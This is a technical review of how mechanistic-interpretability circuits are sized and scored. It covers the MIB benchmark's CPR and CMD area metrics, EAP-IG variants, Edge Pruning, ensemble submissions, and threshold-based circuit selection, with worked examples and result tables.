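A faithfulness target selects one point on the curve, and a different target can change which method looks better. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, scores the whole curve by measuring faithfulness at nine circuit sizes and summarising the results in two numbers. Other researchers have tried to replace the cutoff with methods that filter the edges, learn which ones to keep, or derive the circuit's size from a target for behaviour or error.

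### Two areas from one curve

MIB measures normalised faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, using a logit difference as the metric and corrupted-input ablation outside the circuit. The sizes are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the graph (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Researchers submit either one circuit per size or a score for every edge. If they submit scores, the benchmark keeps the top-scoring edges at each size.

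Some methods choose nodes instead of edges, so MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit keeps only part of a node's output, each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge. For example, if a circuit keeps 192 of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 head's output, each of the head's outgoing edges counts as a quarter of an edge.

Let f(k) be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges. The two scores are the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD):

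CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1, and MIB approximates them with a sum over the tested sizes. A high CPR and a low CMD are good.

Suppose a method's circuits keep 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the edges and have faithfulness scores of 0.6, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0. If each circuit represents a quarter of the range, then

CPR = (0.6 + 1.2 + 1.4 + 1.0)/4 = 1.05

CMD = (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.25

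CPR is an average of faithfulness scores, so it can exceed 1 when circuits outperform the full model. IOI circuits that leave out the negative name movers can do this. On IOI in Gemma-2, a 2-billion-parameter model, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 5.6 for ordinary EAP-IG circuits.

CMD treats any departure from the model as an error. A second method with scores of 0.6, 1, 1 and 1 has a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1, so it is worse than the first by CPR and better by CMD. The two numbers are related by

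CMD = 1 − CPR + 2A

where A is the area of the curve above 1. In the first example A is (0.2 + 0.4)/4 = 0.15, which gives 1 − 1.05 + 0.30 = 0.25. If no circuit outperforms the model, A is 0 and the two scores rank methods identically.

### How much each size counts

Large circuits dominate both scores because the integrals weight equal ranges of k equally, and the nine sizes are close together at the small end and far apart at the large end.

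| Circuit size | Edges in GPT-2 small | Share of the range up to the next size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.3% |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 325 | 1% |
| 2% | 650 | 3% |
| 5% | 1,625 | 5% |
| 10% | 3,249 | 10% |
| 20% | 6,498 | 30% |
| 50% | 16,246 | 50% |

The largest circuits anyone submits contain half the model's edges, which leaves the upper half of the size range unmeasured. MIB appears to fill this gap with a straight line up to the full model, judging by the scores of randomly chosen circuits. If faithfulness stayed at 0 up to half the edges and then rose in a straight line to 1, CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits score between 0.68 and 0.75 in Arad and colleagues' results.

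Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, which is one hundredth of the full range of circuit sizes. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0 up to 2% of the edges and 1 from 5% upwards, with a straight line in between, its CMD would be about 0.035. The benchmark's CMD for both EAP and EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small is 0.03, and a score that low doesn't guarantee that any circuit small enough for a person to study is usable.

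Two different curves can also have the same area. Suppose method A's circuits score 0.9 at every size short of the full model, while method B's score 0 below 10% of the edges and 1 from there on. Both methods have a CPR of 0.9 and a CMD of 0.1. A is better for a researcher who needs 85% faithfulness, because its 32-edge circuit already passes. If the target is 95%, B is better because it needs about 3,249 edges, while A reaches that score only with the full model.

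### One method, two sets of circuits

A circuit scores well on CPR if it includes the edges that help with the task. To score well on CMD, it also needs the edges that hurt performance, in roughly the right balance. Nikankin and colleagues explain that MIB therefore ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so one set of edge scores produces two sets of circuits.

When CMD and CPR are computed from the same curve, CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its CMD would be at least 0.85 if the same circuits produced both scores. Its reported CMD is 0.03, which shows how different the circuits behind the two scores can be. A method can therefore score well on both measures without finding one circuit that is good in both ways.

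*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly identify strong negative components. These methods include such components because of their high absolute scores, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

The objection describes a real problem with small circuits, but the full model contains the same negative components and has a faithfulness of 1. A small circuit scores badly because it includes the negative components without enough of the helpful ones that normally outweigh them. A different selection rule could correct the balance without changing the edge scores or CMD.

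### Filtering, balancing and optimising the selection

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models ran a competition on MIB. Three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they turned them into circuits, using three techniques that they also combined.

The first, bootstrapping, removes edges whose scores are unstable across samples of the data. The researchers draw ten new datasets by sampling the training prompts with replacement and score every edge on each. If an edge's scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they compute the interval

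μ ± 1.96 · σ/√10

and keep the edge only if the whole interval lies on the correct side of a fixed significance threshold.

If the threshold is 0, an edge with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over ten resamples has an interval from −0.011 to 0.051, so the filter removes it. With 100 resamples, the same mean and standard deviation would give an interval from 0.010 to 0.030, and the filter would keep the edge, even though the extra resamples add no new prompts. In a bootstrap, the standard deviation across resamples already estimates the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples makes the interval too narrow. The "95%" label is therefore misleading, and the number of resamples affects which edges the filter keeps, just as a cutoff does.

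On the validation data, bootstrapping raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from 2.93 to 3.19. But it worsened CMD for IOI in both GPT-2 small, from 0.0411 to 0.0965, and Qwen-2.5, from 0.0254 to 0.2849. This may be because the filter removes so many edges that the largest circuits, which account for most of the area, can't reach their full size.

CPR also varied with the number of resamples on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. It was 1.39 with five, 1.25 with ten and 1.08 with fifteen, compared with 1.24 for the unfiltered scores. The validation set for that task has only 50 questions, so some of this variation may be noise.

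The second technique compromises between signed and absolute ranking by reserving a share r of the circuit for the most helpful edges. With r = 0.6, a 200-edge circuit contains the 120 most helpful edges and the 80 strongest remaining edges of either sign. Nikankin and colleagues chose r separately for each model and task from nine values between 0.3 and 0.9, so the researcher has to choose a ratio as well as a size.

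The third, integer linear programming, replaces the greedy search with a solver that maximises the circuit's total score. To keep the circuit connected, the solver requires every included node to have at least one incoming and one outgoing edge, except at the input and the logits.

A circuit with a higher total score isn't necessarily better. In the earlier example of a graph with two paths, the greedy search picked the path with scores of 0.4 and 0.5. The solver picks the path with 0.9 and 0.1 because its total is 1.0 instead of 0.9. But if the edge that scores 0.1 carries little information, what the stronger edge carries barely reaches the output. This may partly explain why much higher totals hardly improved faithfulness.

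The combination of integer programming and the ratio rule gave these results for CMD on public test data:

| Model and task | Greedy search | Integer programming and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.1846 | 0.1820 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.0880 | 0.0907 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 0.0458 | 0.0451 |

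Four results improved, but the largest change was for the worse, on IOI in Gemma-2. The ratio probably contributed nothing to the GPT-2 result. On the validation data, every ratio of 0.6 or higher gave a CMD of 0.0370, the same as integer programming alone, and every lower ratio gave 0.0416.

That pattern is odd, because a circuit that satisfies a minimum of 60% positive edges also satisfies a minimum of 30%, so relaxing the minimum shouldn't make the solver stop selecting it. The code may have enforced the ratio differently from the published formula, or the solver may not always have found the best solution.

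### Learning which edges to keep

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues replaced edge scores with mask values learned by gradient descent. Each edge has a mask value z between 0 and 1 and carries z times the ordinary activation plus (1 − z) times the corrupted one. Training adjusts all the mask values together so that the circuit's output stays close to the full model's while most of the values go to 0.

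Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Ensemble Strategies for Circuit Localization Methods*, set out the formula for a mask:

s = σ((2/3) · log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here log α is the number training adjusts for each edge, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The second line stretches that range slightly past 0 and 1, then clips values outside those limits, so a mask can be exactly 0 or 1. With u = 0.5, a log α of −3 gives a mask of 0, a log α of 0 gives 0.5, and a log α of 3 gives 1.

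Edge Pruning adjusts its masks together, so it can keep one of two redundant edges where EAP might drop both. Lowering both masks makes the circuit's output worse, so the optimization tends to restore at least one.

Bhaskar and colleagues reported that their GPT-2 circuits needed fewer than half as many edges as equally faithful circuits from earlier methods. This ratio applies at one level of faithfulness and can differ at others.

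The method still needs a sparsity target, the minimum share of edges to remove. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, write it as

1 − |H|/|G| ≥ c

where |H| and |G| are the numbers of edges in the circuit and the full graph. If c is 0.94, the circuit can keep at most 6% of the edges, or 1,949 of the 32,491 in GPT-2 small. This is a limit on size, like EAP's top-n cutoff. Changing it also changes the training, so a researcher who wants a circuit of another size has to train again or rank the edges by their mask values.

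Gu and colleagues tried to reduce the cost by running EAP first. Their hybrid removes the edges with very low EAP scores, uses the remaining scores to set the starting masks, then runs Edge Pruning. They tested it on IOI in GPT-2 small with 200 training prompts and 36,084 test prompts. All three methods removed about 94% of the edges:

| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
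| EAP | 3.13 | – | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and produced a circuit of about the same quality. EAP alone reached 90% of Edge Pruning's logit difference in four seconds, so the extra faithfulness takes a lot more time with either of the slower methods.

The hybrid also kept four attention heads that help suppress the repeated name. EAP alone missed some of these heads at high sparsity, which is consistent with the low scores Syed and colleagues found for edges from the same part of the circuit.

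The hybrid has two cutoffs, where Edge Pruning has one. A stricter EAP cutoff would leave fewer edges for Edge Pruning to process, but could remove the weak edges that the hybrid is meant to keep. Gu and colleagues didn't tune the EAP cutoff, and they tested only one model and task.

### Ensembles and the ranking of methods

An ensemble combines several methods in the hope that their errors differ. Mondorf and colleagues built three for the BlackboxNLP competition:

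- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP, from EAP-IG, and from a version of EAP-IG that blends activations inside the model instead of the input embeddings.
- The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG's scores as starting masks for 1,000 steps of Edge Pruning.
- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from all three attribution methods with those from the sequential ensemble.

The researchers also tried taking each edge's maximum score across the methods, which resembles keeping an edge if any method would keep it, and its minimum score, which resembles keeping it only if all of them would. The plain average worked best.

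The sequential ensemble has many more settings than the methods it combines. Mondorf and colleagues tuned ten of them, including the sparsity target, with an automated search. For multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the search returned a target of 1.05. No circuit can lose 105% of its edges, so this target can only act as constant pressure to remove more edges.

The search minimised CMD minus CPR on the validation data. CPR was often around 2 while CMD was a few hundredths, so this objective rewards CPR far more than closeness to the model. The results on MIB's private test data reflect this. The table also includes Nikankin and colleagues' submission and a method by Brunello and colleagues that scores whole paths from input to output.

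| Method | CMD, GPT-2 IOI | CMD, Qwen IOI | CMD, Qwen multiple choice | CPR, GPT-2 IOI | CPR, Qwen IOI | CPR, Qwen multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |
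| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in all three settings, although it ties with the parallel ensemble on IOI in Qwen. On CMD it beats EAP-IG only on the multiple-choice questions, where the private test has just 50 prompts. None of the new methods beats EAP-IG on CMD for IOI.

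Arad and colleagues reported more favourable competition results in November 2025, with all the submissions matching or beating the strongest baselines. However, their baseline figures for these three settings match the public-test figures that Mondorf and colleagues copied from the original benchmark, while the submissions were scored on the private test. Most of the gains in CMD disappear when the submissions are compared with the EAP-IG row above, which also uses the private test.

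Comparing scores across papers is also risky. Mondorf and colleagues couldn't precisely reproduce the published baselines. On the public test for IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's CPR is 1.85 in the original benchmark but 2.49 in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments. That difference of 0.64 is much larger than the 0.02 improvement Nikankin and colleagues report for the same setting, from 2.49 to 2.51.

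EAP-IG beats EAP on CPR in all 11 of MIB's combinations of language model and task. On CMD, it does better in four, ties in four and does worse in three. Researchers who care about CPR therefore have a clear reason to compute the extra gradients that EAP-IG needs, but for CMD the choice depends on the particular model and task.

More accurate edge scores don't reliably produce better circuits. Exact activation patching had a higher CPR than EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.30 against 1.85), but a lower CPR on both Qwen tasks (1.21 against 1.63, and 0.85 against 1.16). Exact scores still don't capture interactions between edges.

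The ablation used to score edges also matters, because MIB always tests circuits with corrupted activations. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored edges with corrupted activations, 0.29 with mean activations, and 0.30 with Li and Janson's optimal ablation. The gap between corrupted activations and the other two is much larger than the differences among the leading methods.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" because the best method depends on the metric. They didn't compare running times, although the sequential and hybrid ensembles have to train a mask and EAP-IG doesn't. MIB's leaderboard is still open to new methods.

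### Setting an error rate or a behaviour target

Averaging over sizes helps compare methods, but a researcher studying a circuit still has to choose its size. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) proposes a single threshold for all edges' contributions, together with a statistical test. The test limits the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of wrongly including at least one edge.

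Such a limit has to be strict because there are so many edges. If none of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small had any effect, and each had a 5% chance of passing its test, about 1,625 would pass by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each edge then has to pass at a significance level of about 0.0000015, so its estimated effect must be at least roughly 4.8 standard errors from zero instead of the usual 1.96.

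An error rate has a clearer meaning than an arbitrary number of edges, but a statistically significant effect can still be tiny. Suppose an edge's true average effect is 0.001 and its effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 1,000 prompts, the average effect is about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the edge usually fails the significance test. With 10,000 prompts, it is 5 standard errors from zero and the edge will probably pass. Most edges in a trained model have some small effect, so the circuit can keep growing as the researcher adds prompts. The researcher still has to choose the error rate and the number of prompts, and also needs a minimum effect size to exclude trivial edges.

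An unofficial summary on Papernotes, a website of research notes, describes a different way to set the paper's threshold and doesn't mention family-wise error. In this account, the researcher chooses how much of the model's behaviour to retain, such as 95%. A binary search repeatedly halves the range of possible circuit sizes to look for the highest score threshold that meets the target. Fifteen tests are enough for GPT-2 small because 2¹⁵ is slightly more than its 32,491 possible sizes.

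The method also adds some edges from just below the threshold, in case noise has pushed them under it. If the circuit has no path from input to output, the method restores edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a 95% target gives a circuit of about 750 edges, or 2.3% of the total.

A binary search works reliably only if larger circuits are always at least as faithful, which Elimadi's curves already contradict. The figures on Papernotes contradict it too. They give the extra loss when each circuit runs alone, compared with the full model, and a lower number is better:

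| Edges | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| 75 | 2.718 |
| 750 | 0.758 |
| 1,500 | 1.138 |

The 1,500-edge circuit does worse than the 750-edge one, so a search that tested the larger size first could go on to try even more edges and never find the smaller circuit.

The choice of behaviour to retain also matters, because the same circuit can meet a 95% target on one measure and fall far short on another. An extra loss of 0.758 means the circuit typically gives the correct token less than half the probability the full model does (e^0.758 ≈ 2.1). A researcher therefore has to choose the measure, the percentage and the width of the band below the threshold.

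As evidence that the method is stable, Papernotes reports that raising the target from 90% to 99% changed CPR by only 0.012. But CPR averages over the whole range of circuit sizes, so it mainly tests the ranking of the edges and hardly depends on which circuit the threshold selects. A better test would measure the size and faithfulness of the selected circuit at each target.
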